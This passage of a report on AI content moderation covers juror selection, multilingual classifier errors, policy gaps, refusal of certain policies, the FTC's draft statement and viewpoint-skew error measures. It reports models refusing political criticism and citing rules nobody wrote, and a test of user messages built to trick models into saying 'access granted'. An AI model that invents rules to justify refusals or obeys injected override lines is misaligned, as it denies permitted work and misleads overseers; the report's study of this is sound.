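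"Jury Learning" reports a study in which 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch were asked to design juries of raters to judge comments. Sixteen of the designs could be analysed. The raters behind the original collection were 74% White. Compared with those raters, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White members and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary members. The new juries reached a different verdict from a standard classifier on about 14% of comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed about those comments 46% of the time, against 37% for comments whose verdict stayed the same.

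The study had no independent standard of correctness for contested comments, so it could not establish whether the changed verdicts were better. A more diverse jury doesn't necessarily pass more speech either, and six of the moderators expected theirs to rate more comments as toxic. The method predicted the chosen jurors' own scores with an average error 41% lower than the standard classifier's. It is valuable because it makes the platform state whose judgement the reviewer imitates.

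### What newer tests have found

If language models had learned to judge words by what they do rather than how they look, they might have made juries unnecessary. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open models on this in eleven languages, using HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose sentences native speakers wrote or checked. Some sentences were harmless but looked hateful, for instance because they quoted an insult to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table gives the error rates of the two largest models in four of the languages.

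| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| French | 30% | 12% | 63% | 5% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Both models flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi because they recognised little of anything in that language. A test that counted only false holds would therefore make Hindi speakers appear to be the best treated.

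Larger models still did worse in Arabic and Hindi than in the nine other languages. Averaged over those nine, the AUROC for separating hateful from harmless sentences rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for each of the larger models. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than chance. Native speakers labelling the same sentences scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so people could usually tell the hateful sentences from the harmless ones.

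Developers built these models to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate posts, and the largest has only eight billion parameters. Frontier models would probably do better. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that existing tools rely on vocabulary. Their numbers come from public test sets, though, so anyone can rerun the tests. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* recommends continually testing automated moderation on the users most at risk. The Hindi results show why such tests have to cover both kinds of error.

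Insiders often disagree, although the worked example assumed that its two agreed. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had 21 raters judge posts containing slurs that their own communities had reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement was no higher than 0.33 on any question, on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters couldn't agree on whether a use was reclaimed, and they agreed only slightly more on whether a reviewer should report the post as hate speech. In interviews, they traced their views to where they grew up, what languages they spoke and how people had used the word against them. The raters came from professional networks in AI research, so they may have been more alike than members of their communities generally are.

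Two members of a community are enough to reveal a possible mistake but too few to settle whether it is one. If 70% of the community would pass a post, two randomly chosen members will both pass it 49% of the time, disagree 42% of the time, and both vote to hold it 9% of the time.

Chance and colleagues also asked each rater to judge the post twice, first imagining an author from the community and then an outsider. They compared the answers with scores from Google's Perspective. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's score differed by an average of 0.14 from the share of raters who wanted the post reported when they imagined an outsider, but by 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. None of those posts scored below 0.40. In effect, Perspective scores these posts as if outsiders wrote them. Chance and colleagues oppose correcting this by having the reviewer guess the author's identity,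 because that would support surveillance. A platform can get some of the same information from the surrounding conversation, the norms of the forum, or an explanation the author volunteers on appeal.

### Four rules for the reviewer

An opinion's rarity is not evidence that a post violates a policy against things such as threats and harassment. A post calling for a parliament chosen by lottery should pass even if the reviewer has never seen one before. However, the reviewer should trust its estimate of how likely a post is to violate the policy less when the post is unusual, because it has had few similar posts to learn from. A high estimate on unfamiliar wording is therefore a reason to ask a person rather than to hold the post with more confidence.

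The reviewer should judge conduct, meaning what a post does and to whom, rather than popularity. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which may be part of grooming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but is harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A list of forbidden words would treat both messages alike. Sabadin and colleagues expect reviewers that judge conduct to work more evenly across languages, but they haven't tested this because nobody has built the test sets. They also acknowledge that this approach reduces privacy, since a reviewer that needs more context has to read more of people's ordinary conversations.

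When the meaning is in doubt, the reviewer should consult people with relevant knowledge, usually someone who speaks the dialect or knows the community. This applies to hunters, gamers and evangelical Christians as much as to ethnic minorities. The reviewer should ask them what the words mean in this setting, not whether they like the post. The platform needs to employ such people. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) relays one employee's account that Meta had at times cut moderation teams by half or two-thirds.

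The same standard of harm should apply to everyone. A threat in a minority dialect is still a threat, and belonging to one persecuted group doesn't entitle anybody to attack another. But an equal standard can give different verdicts on the same word, because the word can be harmful in one use and harmless in another. The raters in the study by Chance and colleagues seem to have reasoned this way. When they considered a use derogatory, they tended to judge it the same way whichever group the writer belonged to, although the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

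Quick fixes can conflict with these rules. A platform that receives complaints about false holds in a dialect may raise the threshold for holding posts in that dialect. Sabadin and colleagues point out that this also weakens protection for the dialect's speakers, who are often the targets of abuse written in it. The platform needs to make the reviewer better at telling harmful posts in the dialect from harmless ones, which requires labels from people who understand it.

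### Whether fringe speech deserves extra suspicion

Some fringe movements produce more threats and abuse than the general public, and a reviewer that ignores this loses useful information. Suppose 10% of posts from one movement's supporters break the policy, compared with 1% of other posts, and a post contains an ambiguous phrase that is five times as common in violations as in innocent posts. The probability of a violation is then about 36% if the poster supports the movement and 5% otherwise. In the safety-first case with no human help, the threshold for holding a post is one in six, or about 17%, so the reviewer would hold the supporter's post and pass the other person's, even though the wording is identical.

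If the figures are right, that policy minimises expected loss, but nearly two-thirds of the supporters whose posts the reviewer holds on this evidence have done nothing wrong. They lose their posts because of what other people with similar opinions wrote. The figures may also be wrong, because the 10% comes from earlier labels. If the raters misread the movement's idiom, the reviewer will treat their mistakes as grounds for more suspicion. Extra scrutiny also finds extra violations, which makes the movement look worse next time even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

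A platform can use group rates to decide how many of the movement's posts people check, while requiring the same evidence from the post itself before any hold. Some information about a group's conduct should still count. If the group organising Thursday's gathering attacked a counting centre last year, "make sure they can't do it again" is more alarming coming from its organisers, however many people share their view of the election.

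With this restraint, the reviewer will underestimate the risk from the movement's posts and pass some violations it could have caught. Missing some insults seems better than punishing people by association. For threats and home addresses, the platform can lower the escalation threshold for all users, which catches more of the dangerous posts without singling out an opinion.

### Who decides whose judgement counts

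Whoever selects the jurors can control the verdict. A platform run by conservatives or progressives could fill the jury with people who share its politics and call them the people with relevant knowledge. Gordon and colleagues concede that, with their own method, someone who selects racist jurors will get a racist model.

Majority voting also involves a choice about whose judgments count. In the dataset Gordon and colleagues used, it amounted to a jury that was 74% White, a result of who had signed up to label comments. Nobody had to defend that jury because nobody had openly chosen it. Choosing jurors deliberately is political too, but users can see the choice and argue with it. Gordon and colleagues propose that platforms publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. They compare the resulting arguments to an American court procedure for challenging the removal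 of a juror on improper grounds.

Much of the difficulty goes away if the platform separates what a post means from whether the policy should allow it. Insiders have better evidence about meaning. In the worked example, the two insiders knew that the coded phrase was an attack, and the eight outsiders could have accepted this once somebody explained it. Nobody needed special authority over the policy, which forbade attacks on groups regardless of who recognised them. On this view, insiders serve as expert witnesses, and others can check their claims against how the community uses the phrase.

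The separation fails when informed people agree on what the speech means but disagree about its harm. Some members of a community want a reclaimed slur kept out of public view even when their friends use it fondly, and no choice of raters will resolve that disagreement. The policy writers have to decide how to treat such uses and state the rule in words that users can read and dispute.

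## Applying a written policy without adding the model's own views

A plainly worded rule can still leave the reviewer a lot to decide. A policy might ban "hateful" posts without specifying whether a call for mass deportation is hateful, or ban "misleading" posts without specifying whether a true figure given without context is misleading. The reviewer must give a verdict anyway, so it has to rely on something other than the policy.

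### How a model fills a gap

When a policy leaves a word like "hateful" undefined, the model falls back on a meaning it picked up in training. A language model first learns patterns from large amounts of text, in which "hateful" appears beside some opinions more often than others. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American campaign groups, point out that this second stage always involves value judgements. They cite a warning from researchers that even a broadly representative group of raters would probably pass on their society's current norms. Nobody at the platform chose the resulting meaning of "hateful", and it may change with the next version of the model.

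OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models, to label content under a policy supplied by the customer. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says that developers can apply "any policy, including ones they write themselves". These models follow policies better than the general models OpenAI started from, but they still make many mistakes. In an internal test reported in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once and got credit for a text only if its labels were right under all of them. The larger safeguard model did this 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for its general counterpart. This scoring is strict, since a reviewer that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time if its errors were independent.

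OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it is supposed to interpret. A platform can't assume that a reviewer used a rule just because it was in the prompt.

The answer format can make the problem worse. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes software that makes the model end its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", with no label for cases the policy doesn't cover. Bachar and colleagues gave their models a code for an inconclusive definition, but the models rarely used it, so the instructions also have to explain what counts as a gap in the policy.

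When a policy defines its terms well, the reviewer has fewer gaps to report. LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* offers a policy template that starts with a list of key terms and their meanings. Filling in the template is the hard part. In *OpenAI's Teen Safety Policy Pack*, ludovic-openai calls defining policies one of the biggest challenges developers face.

### Two posts about immigration

Suppose a platform has this rule: "Remove hateful posts. A post is hateful if it attacks people because of their race, religion, nationality or immigration status." Two residents of the same town write:

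- "Illegal immigrants are ruining this town. Deport them all."
- "Supporters of deportation are ruining this town. Kick them all out."

The reviewer should start by quoting the words of the rule that might apply, here "attacks people because of their … immigration status". If it can't find words to quote, it has no grounds for a hold. Anyone can check a quotation against the policy, but they can't check a model's account of its own thinking in the same way.

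Next, it should break the rule into elements and say which ones each post meets.

| Element of the rule | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at people | Yes | Yes |
| Because of a listed trait | Yes, immigration status | No, the rule doesn't list political opinion |
| An attack | Unclear | Unclear |

The second post is allowed whatever "attack" means, because a violation needs all three elements and the post lacks at least one of the others. Whether the first post breaks the rule depends only on the meaning of "attack". The post blames a whole group for the town's troubles and demands something that governments actually do. Whether a reader finds the demand cruel or sensible is not an element of the rule.

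The reviewer should then apply the same rule to a post that has the opposite sympathies but meets the same two clear elements, such as "American citizens are ruining this town. Ship them all out." Nationality is on the list. The second post doesn't work as a test because it passes for a different reason. If the reviewer would dismiss the post about citizens as exaggeration but call the deportation post an attack, its definition of "attack" may depend on whose side the author is on. The platform should give the model the test post in a separate session, so that the model doesn't repeat its first verdict just to be consistent.

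A demand to deport immigrants is more realistic than a demand to expel citizens, and probably more frightening, because governments deport immigrants but not their own citizens. A platform that thinks this difference matters can write it into the rule, for instance by covering a demand to expel people only if they could really be expelled, but the reviewer shouldn't add that condition on its own.

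The reviewer should report the remaining gap in the policy and explain that "attacks" could mean any hostile generalisation about a group, in which case the deportation post comes down, or only insults, threats and dehumanising language, in which case it stays up. The policy staff can then choose a reading once, write it into the rule, and reopen earlier decisions that depended on the same word.

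The platform also needs a default for posts awaiting that choice. Under the safety-first costs used earlier, the reviewer holds any post with more than a one-in-six chance of breaking the policy. If it saw a 20% chance that the policy writers meant the broader reading of "attacks", it would take down every post like this one, and a lot of political speech would be lost. When the policy has a gap, letting posts through is the better default, except where the possible harm is grave and hard to undo.

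Now suppose each author adds, "They are parasites." On any sensible reading, calling people parasites is an attack, so the reviewer should hold the first post. It should still pass the second, which insults people for their politics. Holding both or passing both would be more balanced, but it would replace the platform's rule with the reviewer's own. The owner may have decided that immigrants need protection from abuse that their political opponents don't need, or may never have thought about it. The reviewer should apply the rule as written and report that it protects immigrants from this insult but not their political opponents.

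The reviewer should also use the policy's definition of "misleading". Suppose one person writes that immigrants commit more crime than citizens, and another writes that they commit less. Neither specifies a country, a period or a kind of crime. If the policy counts missing context as misleading, both posts break it. If it covers only false claims, the reviewer needs evidence about a particular place, which may well support one post and contradict the other. Treating the posts equally means applying the same test to both, which can produce different verdicts.

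### Models that cite rules nobody seems to have written

The Oversight Board's July 2026 study shows why the reviewer should have to quote the policy. The ten models tested refused 34% of requests to write criticism of the authorities in places that restrict speech, compared with 14% elsewhere. The Board ran its tests in March, in English, from an internet address in Australia, so local bans on criticising foreign rulers didn't apply. It asked for a protest flyer and a limerick about each of four targets in each of ten places, and repeated every request five times.

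Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) highlights China, where the models refused 45% of requests. After accounting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places as for the others. The plausible range is wide, from about 3 to 27, because the sample includes so few places.

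Some models justified refusals with rules that didn't seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it wrote that it couldn't make a protest flyer about him "or any other political leader", yet it produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused requests from testers in Australia on the grounds that it couldn't break Thailand's laws against insulting the king. The Board cautions that such explanations sound authoritative to readers but don't reliably show why a model refused.

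The Board couldn't establish the cause of the gap. Local law doesn't fully explain it, because Taiwan, which protects political speech well, had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Perhaps the models had learned to treat anything close to Chinese politics as delicate. The gap depended on the task. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions about the same targets, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. They also refused over 90% of requests for material justifying or satirising violence, again for both groups. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers or limericks.

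The study tested requests to write, not the review of human posts, so its 34% figure doesn't estimate how often a reviewer would hold back criticism of Xi. A model may avoid writing a flyer because it would be the author, or because the user might get into trouble. Those reasons matter much less when the flyer already exists and the reviewer only has to decide whether it breaks a rule against threats. The gap disappeared when the Board merely changed the kind of request, so we shouldn't assume it reappears in moderation.

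The study does justify checking, because it shows that models can treat similar political requests differently and defend the difference with a general rule that they don't apply consistently. A platform can have its reviewer apply one policy to human-written flyers about Xi and Trump, then compare the verdicts. Requiring the reviewer to quote the policy for every hold should also make it easy to catch an invented ban on criticising political leaders, because the policy won't contain one.

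### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. It ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of developers (the businesses that build products on the model), then those of users. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI wants models to follow this chain and not pursue their own idea of what benefits humanity, because otherwise the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

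In moderation, the platform takes the role of the developer, and its policy is the instruction. Users have no authority over the reviewer, so it should judge a line like "ignore your rules and approve this" as part of the post. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to rank instructions in a similar way, but the training is far from reliable. In one test, user messages were designed to trick the models into saying "access granted" against their instructions. The larger safeguard model resisted 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the general model OpenAI had started from.

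OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". OpenAI also wants models to answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting an agenda. But the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules, which are defaults that developers and users can override.

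Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec, similarly calls for equal depth, engagement and rigour towards different political viewpoints, according to the company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Before each launch, Anthropic tests for this with prompts from across the political spectrum. A model scores badly if it defends one position at length but gives the other a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

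These standards are for a chatbot's answers and don't fully fit a reviewer. A reviewer could write equally long and thoughtful reasons about both immigration posts and still judge one more strictly than the other. An even-handed reviewer applies the same elements and the same threshold to both.

Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should treat operators, the businesses that build on it, rather like fairly trusted employers and follow their unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. It should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and when it objects to a task it should decline openly. OpenAI's Model Spec commits the company not to let its models be used for persecution or for eroding participation in civic life. A ban on one side of a political argument could be a legitimate business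 choice or a form of persecution, depending on who imposes it and on whom.

### When the policy itself takes a side

A reviewer that receives such a ban could obey it, refuse it, or apply it while openly objecting. The last option means enforcing the rule, telling the author the true reason, and recording its disagreement for the people who can change the policy.

Suppose a political party that wants less immigration runs a forum for its supporters, with the rule "No posts in favour of more immigration." The reviewer should enforce it. The ACLU (2026), an American civil-liberties group, quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *Moody* that moderation standards reflect judgements about which viewpoints "are not worthy of promotion". A party is entitled to make such judgements about its own forum, and people who disagree can easily post elsewhere. The reviewer still has to read the rule narrowly,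 so a member who questions the party's migration figures hasn't broken it. It also has to give the real reason for a hold, because calling a post "hateful" when it only argued for more immigration is false and insulting.

The same rule is much harder to accept on a platform that carries most of a country's political conversation. In the United States, the owner may well have a constitutional right to impose it, but that right is against the government and doesn't protect the platform's speakers, who can't easily take their audience elsewhere. The reviewer should object to such a rule, and should apply it only if the platform publishes it and tells authors when it is the reason for a hold. If the owner publishes neutral rules but privately tells the reviewer to hold pro-immigration posts as "spam", the reviewer should refuse, because obeying would mean lying to every author affected.

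An owner who wanted to silence half the country used to need thousands of moderators, some of whom would have resigned or talked to journalists. A model that only records its disagreement in a log puts up much less resistance. This is a strong argument for the model to refuse in extreme cases, such as an order to hold back every post supporting one candidate in the week before an election.

A short, published list of things the reviewer won't do is easier to defend than letting it refuse any policy it considers unfair. The developer's training shapes what a model considers unfair, so a general power to refuse would replace each platform owner's politics with the developer's wherever the model is used. The list should include enforcing hidden viewpoint rules and silencing one side of an election on a platform that most voters depend on. Deciding when a platform has become that important takes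 judgement, and the developer should do it in advance.

Suppose a ministry sends every post in the country through the reviewer with the rule "No criticism of the king." The reviewer should refuse. The ministry isn't editing its own publication, and nobody can leave for another forum. A hold may also identify the author to the police. The Oversight Board notes that laws punishing criticism of the government are incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

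The reviewer should turn down the whole job at the start and say so. If it declines one post at a time, it is abstaining, and the ministry may by default withhold any post without a verdict. Secretly passing the banned posts might protect some dissidents, which is a serious consideration, but no other platform can rely on a model that falsifies its verdicts whenever it disapproves of a policy. Refusal denies the ministry the use of the reviewer's model, though it won't stop a determined ministry from downloading a model like gpt-oss-safeguard and giving it the rule.

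A private platform that receives a takedown order from the same ministry is in a different position, because it may have staff in the country whom the ministry could arrest. The Board describes blocking the post only in that country as a less restrictive way to comply with such orders. Since 2024, Meta has also told users when it removes a post because of a government request. A person should check what each order requires, because an AI reviewer that guessed at foreign law could enforce Thailand's rules on a post from Brisbane.

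### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The US government has proposed using consumer law to address hidden viewpoints in AI. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, released a draft policy statement on AI systems that serve undisclosed ideological aims. The FTC says its commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the draft, after President Trump ordered a statement on state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

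In its draft policy statement, the FTC argues that people expect truthful and accurate answers from AI. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the draft's claim that consumers have no reason to expect outputs "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives". The policy targets deliberate steering, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* describes as leading a model away from a correct answer without telling users. According to the passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could avoid the charge by making clear that its model puts other objectives ahead of those consumers asked for or would expect. Complying with a state law, such as Colorado's AI act, would not excuse steering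 a model.

A policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* points out. At the end of August, the official record still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal.

Groups that seldom agree opposed the FTC's proposal on ideological bias. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) warns against a "Federal Truth Commission". Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, recall that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the news. They argue that the agency likewise can't police claims of objectivity without deciding what is objective.

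Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that there is no unaltered model to return to, since every useful model reflects its developer's choices. They also object that the draft singles out "equity" and efforts to correct "historical injustices", which puts one side of a political debate under suspicion. A later government could use the same power against answers about climate change or vaccines. Disclosure may not protect the plan from legal challenge. The ACLU points to court decisions against laws that required platforms to state their views on politically charged topics. Calvert complains that all but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical, and thinks the Oversight Board's findings deserve more attention.

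These objections are persuasive for a chatbot that answers open questions, where a regulator would have to decide which answer is true, but they seem weaker for a reviewer. Suppose a developer sells a platform a model and says it will follow the platform's policy, but has secretly trained it to hold more posts from one side of the immigration debate. A court could compare the verdicts with the policy without deciding which side is right, so this looks much more like an ordinary false claim about a product. Szóka and colleagues accept that the agency can act against some claims that are easy to disprove, although the cases they cite about the content of books and other media involve health. The platform would still need a clear policy to prove its case. If the rule only banned "hateful" posts, the developer could reply that every post the model held was hateful.

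## What counts as viewpoint skew in a reviewer's errors

Error rates are a better measure of whether a reviewer favours one political side than counts of removed posts, because error rates separate innocent posts from violations before comparing the two sides. Complaints of favouritism usually start from removal counts. These leave out how many posts each side wrote and how many of them broke the policy, so they can falsely suggest unfairness or hide it.

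For each viewpoint, the false-hold rate is the share of innocent posts expressing it that the reviewer holds, and the false-pass rate is the share of violations expressing it that the reviewer passes. Viewpoint skew is a systematic difference in either rate between comparable posts from different viewpoints. "Systematic" rules out gaps that chance could easily produce, and "comparable" means alike in everything that matters under the policy. Skew doesn't depend on motive, so an unintended software fault can cause it.

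### Why removal totals mislead

Suppose sides A and B each publish 10,000 posts, and 10% of A's posts and 5% of B's break the policy. The reviewer catches 80% of violations and holds 3% of innocent posts on each side. The last column shows what happens if it starts to hold 6% of B's innocent posts.

| | Side A | Side B | Side B, false-hold rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
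| Violations held | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Innocent posts held | 270 | 285 | 570 |
| All posts held | 1,070 | 685 | 970 |
| Innocent share of holds | 25% | 42% | 59% |

At first, the reviewer holds back 56% more posts from A than from B, although an innocent post is equally likely to be held back on either side. When the reviewer begins to treat B worse, the totals move closer together, to 1,070 for A and 970 for B, so anyone who judged it by its totals would conclude that it had become fairer.

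Error rates can also mislead if the two sides' innocent posts differ. Suppose the reviewer wrongly holds 9% of angry innocent posts and 1.5% of calm ones, whoever wrote them. If 20% of A's innocent posts are angry and 10% of B's are, the false-hold rates are 3% for A and 2.25% for B. This gap isn't viewpoint skew, because the reviewer treats comparable posts alike. Holding angry posts more often is still a fault, since the policy doesn't forbid anger, and it affects A more. The platform should fix it by teaching the reviewer that anger isn't a violation, without changing how the reviewer treats A's opinions.

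### Fairness measures that can't all be met

Even in the first comparison, B's supporters can complain that 42% of the reviewer's holds on their posts are wrong, compared with 25% for A. The platform can reply that innocent posts on both sides face the same 3% risk of being held. Both are right, and the gap between 42% and 25% comes entirely from B's lower base rate of violations.

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why no adjustment can satisfy both sides. In the symbols used earlier, *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-hold rate. If *u* is the innocent share of holds, then

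*f* = *c* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × *u*/(1 − *u*).

If two sides have the same *c* and the same *u* but different base rates, *f* has to differ. To cut the innocent share of B's held posts to 25% while still catching 80% of B's violations, the reviewer could wrongly hold only 135 of B's 9,500 innocent posts, or 1.4%. A's innocent posts would then be about twice as likely as B's to be held.

The result grew out of an argument over COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The tool's developer answered that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

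Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for probability scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three requirements: that the scores are calibrated for each group, that innocent cases get the same average score in each group, and that violations do too. The two sides show why these clash. If the scores are calibrated, A's must add up to 1,000, the number of its violations, and B's must add up to 500. Call the average score of an innocent post *x* and that of a violation *y*, the same on both sides. Then

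9,000*x* + 1,000*y* = 1,000 and 9,500*x* + 500*y* = 500.

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the reviewer is certain and right about every post. Any real reviewer fails at least one of the three requirements unless the base rates are equal.

A platform therefore has to say which measure it means by "fair". For a reviewer of speech, it should put the false-hold rate first, as it should when capping errors. The share of holds that fall on innocent speech is also worth publishing, because it shows how little a hold may prove about the author.

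Forcing the error rates to match exactly would be a mistake, though. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied decisions about releasing defendants before trial and found that equalising error rates generally requires a different threshold for each group. A reviewer that did this might hold one viewpoint's posts at a 60% chance of a violation and another's at 50%, which would openly discriminate between viewpoints. It makes more sense to apply one threshold to well-calibrated probabilities and look for the cause of any gap in error rates.

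### A stricter threshold or poorer recognition

If the reviewer wrongly holds 6% of B's innocent posts and 3% of A's, the false-hold rates alone don't show why. The false-pass rates can help explain the difference.

| How the reviewer treats a side | Innocent posts held | Violations passed |
|---|---|---|
| Side A | 3% | 20% |
| Side B, with a stricter threshold | 6% | 10% |
| Side B, with poorer recognition | 6% | 30% |

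In the second row, the reviewer holds B's posts on less evidence, so it makes more false holds but misses fewer violations. In the third row, it is worse at telling B's violations from B's innocent posts, so it makes more of both errors. The two faults can also occur together, so a tester should compare the AUROC for separating violations from innocent posts on each side.

The two faults need different remedies. Raising B's effective threshold to match A's fixes the first. Doing the same for the second would reduce false holds only by letting through even more of B's violations, which would leave the people those posts threaten worse off. The second fault calls for better recognition, which requires better training examples or people who understand how B's supporters talk.

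A reviewer can be stricter with one side even if the platform sets a single threshold for everyone. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and posts the reviewer scores at 60% turn out to be violations 60% of the time for side A but only 40% of the time for side B. The reviewer then removes side B's posts on weaker evidence. So calibration has to hold for each side separately, and good calibration on average across the platform doesn't guarantee that.

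### Escalation, delay and severity

Two sides can have the same false-hold rate and still be treated very differently. If the reviewer escalates 2% of side A's innocent posts and 8% of side B's, and the platform hides posts while they await review, B loses far more time in public view, even if moderators eventually approve every post. The platform can measure this as hours hidden per 1,000 innocent posts, which reflects both how often posts wait and for how long. For posts about an upcoming event, it should also count how many were restored too late to be useful.

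A promise of equal speed also has to hold in practice. *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (Savarese, 2026) reports that Meta's two-hour limit for human review in Brazil covered the advertising accounts of both presidential campaigns. Only the recorded waiting times would show whether Meta kept this promise equally for both campaigns, and the promise didn't cover ordinary supporters' accounts.

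Skew in severity means that comparable violations bring different penalties, such as a label for one side and a suspension for the other. A modest skew in holds can also cause it. For example, a platform might suspend anyone with three held posts. If its reviewer wrongly holds 3% of one side's innocent posts and 6% of the other's, and the errors are independent, then among users who each write 50 innocent posts, the platform will wrongly suspend about 19% on the first side and 58% on the second. Doubling the rate of wrongful holds roughly triples the rate of wrongful suspensions, and each suspension also blocks everything the user would have said next.

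Strikes magnify real differences in behaviour in the same way. A side whose members break the rules somewhat more often can end up with many more suspensions, even if the reviewer's errors aren't skewed.

### Unequal suspensions on Twitter after the 2020 election

The most direct evidence comes from *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half a hashtag supporting Joe Biden. By the following summer, the Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely as the Biden supporters to have lost their accounts.

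They had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. Since people dispute who should judge quality, Mosleh and colleagues tried several judges, including professional fact-checkers, politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and groups made up only of Republicans, and the gap remained each time. Conservative users' accounts also scored as more likely to be automated, and platforms may penalise automation for reasons unrelated to politics. The link between conservatism and sharing low-quality news also appeared in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

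Mosleh and colleagues conclude that we should expect a politically neutral rule against misinformation to fall more heavily on conservatives. This is a strong reason not to treat the 4.4 figure as proof of bias, but it doesn't establish that Twitter was even-handed. Twitter didn't give the reason for each suspension, and the quality of the sites someone links to is only a rough guide to whether they broke a rule. Twitter could have punished the side that misbehaved more and still been too harsh on it. Testing for that would require comparing users from each side who had done the same things.

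An earlier study of YouTube comments came closer to that. *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?* (Macpherson, 2025), a research review by a policy director at Public Knowledge, describes the study. Comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to be moderated, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the videos on features such as extreme content, misinformation and a high rate of dislikes. This is the right kind of comparison, but its fairness depends on the features used for balancing. If fact-checkers had been harder on right-leaning videos, balancing on their verdicts would have hidden the effect.

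### When the labels or the policy are slanted

Every error rate depends on someone's judgment about which posts are innocent, so biased labels can create an apparent gap between the two sides' error rates or hide a real one.

On side A, where experts counted 1,000 violations, suppose a politically balanced panel thinks 300 of those posts are innocent. The reviewer held 80% of the 300, or 240. By the panel's labels, its false holds on side A rise from 270 to 510, out of 9,300 innocent posts, and its false-hold rate rises from 3% to 5.5%. If the panel and the experts agree about side B, the rate there stays at 3%. The reviewer now appears to hold A's innocent speech almost twice as often as B's, even though none of its verdicts have changed.

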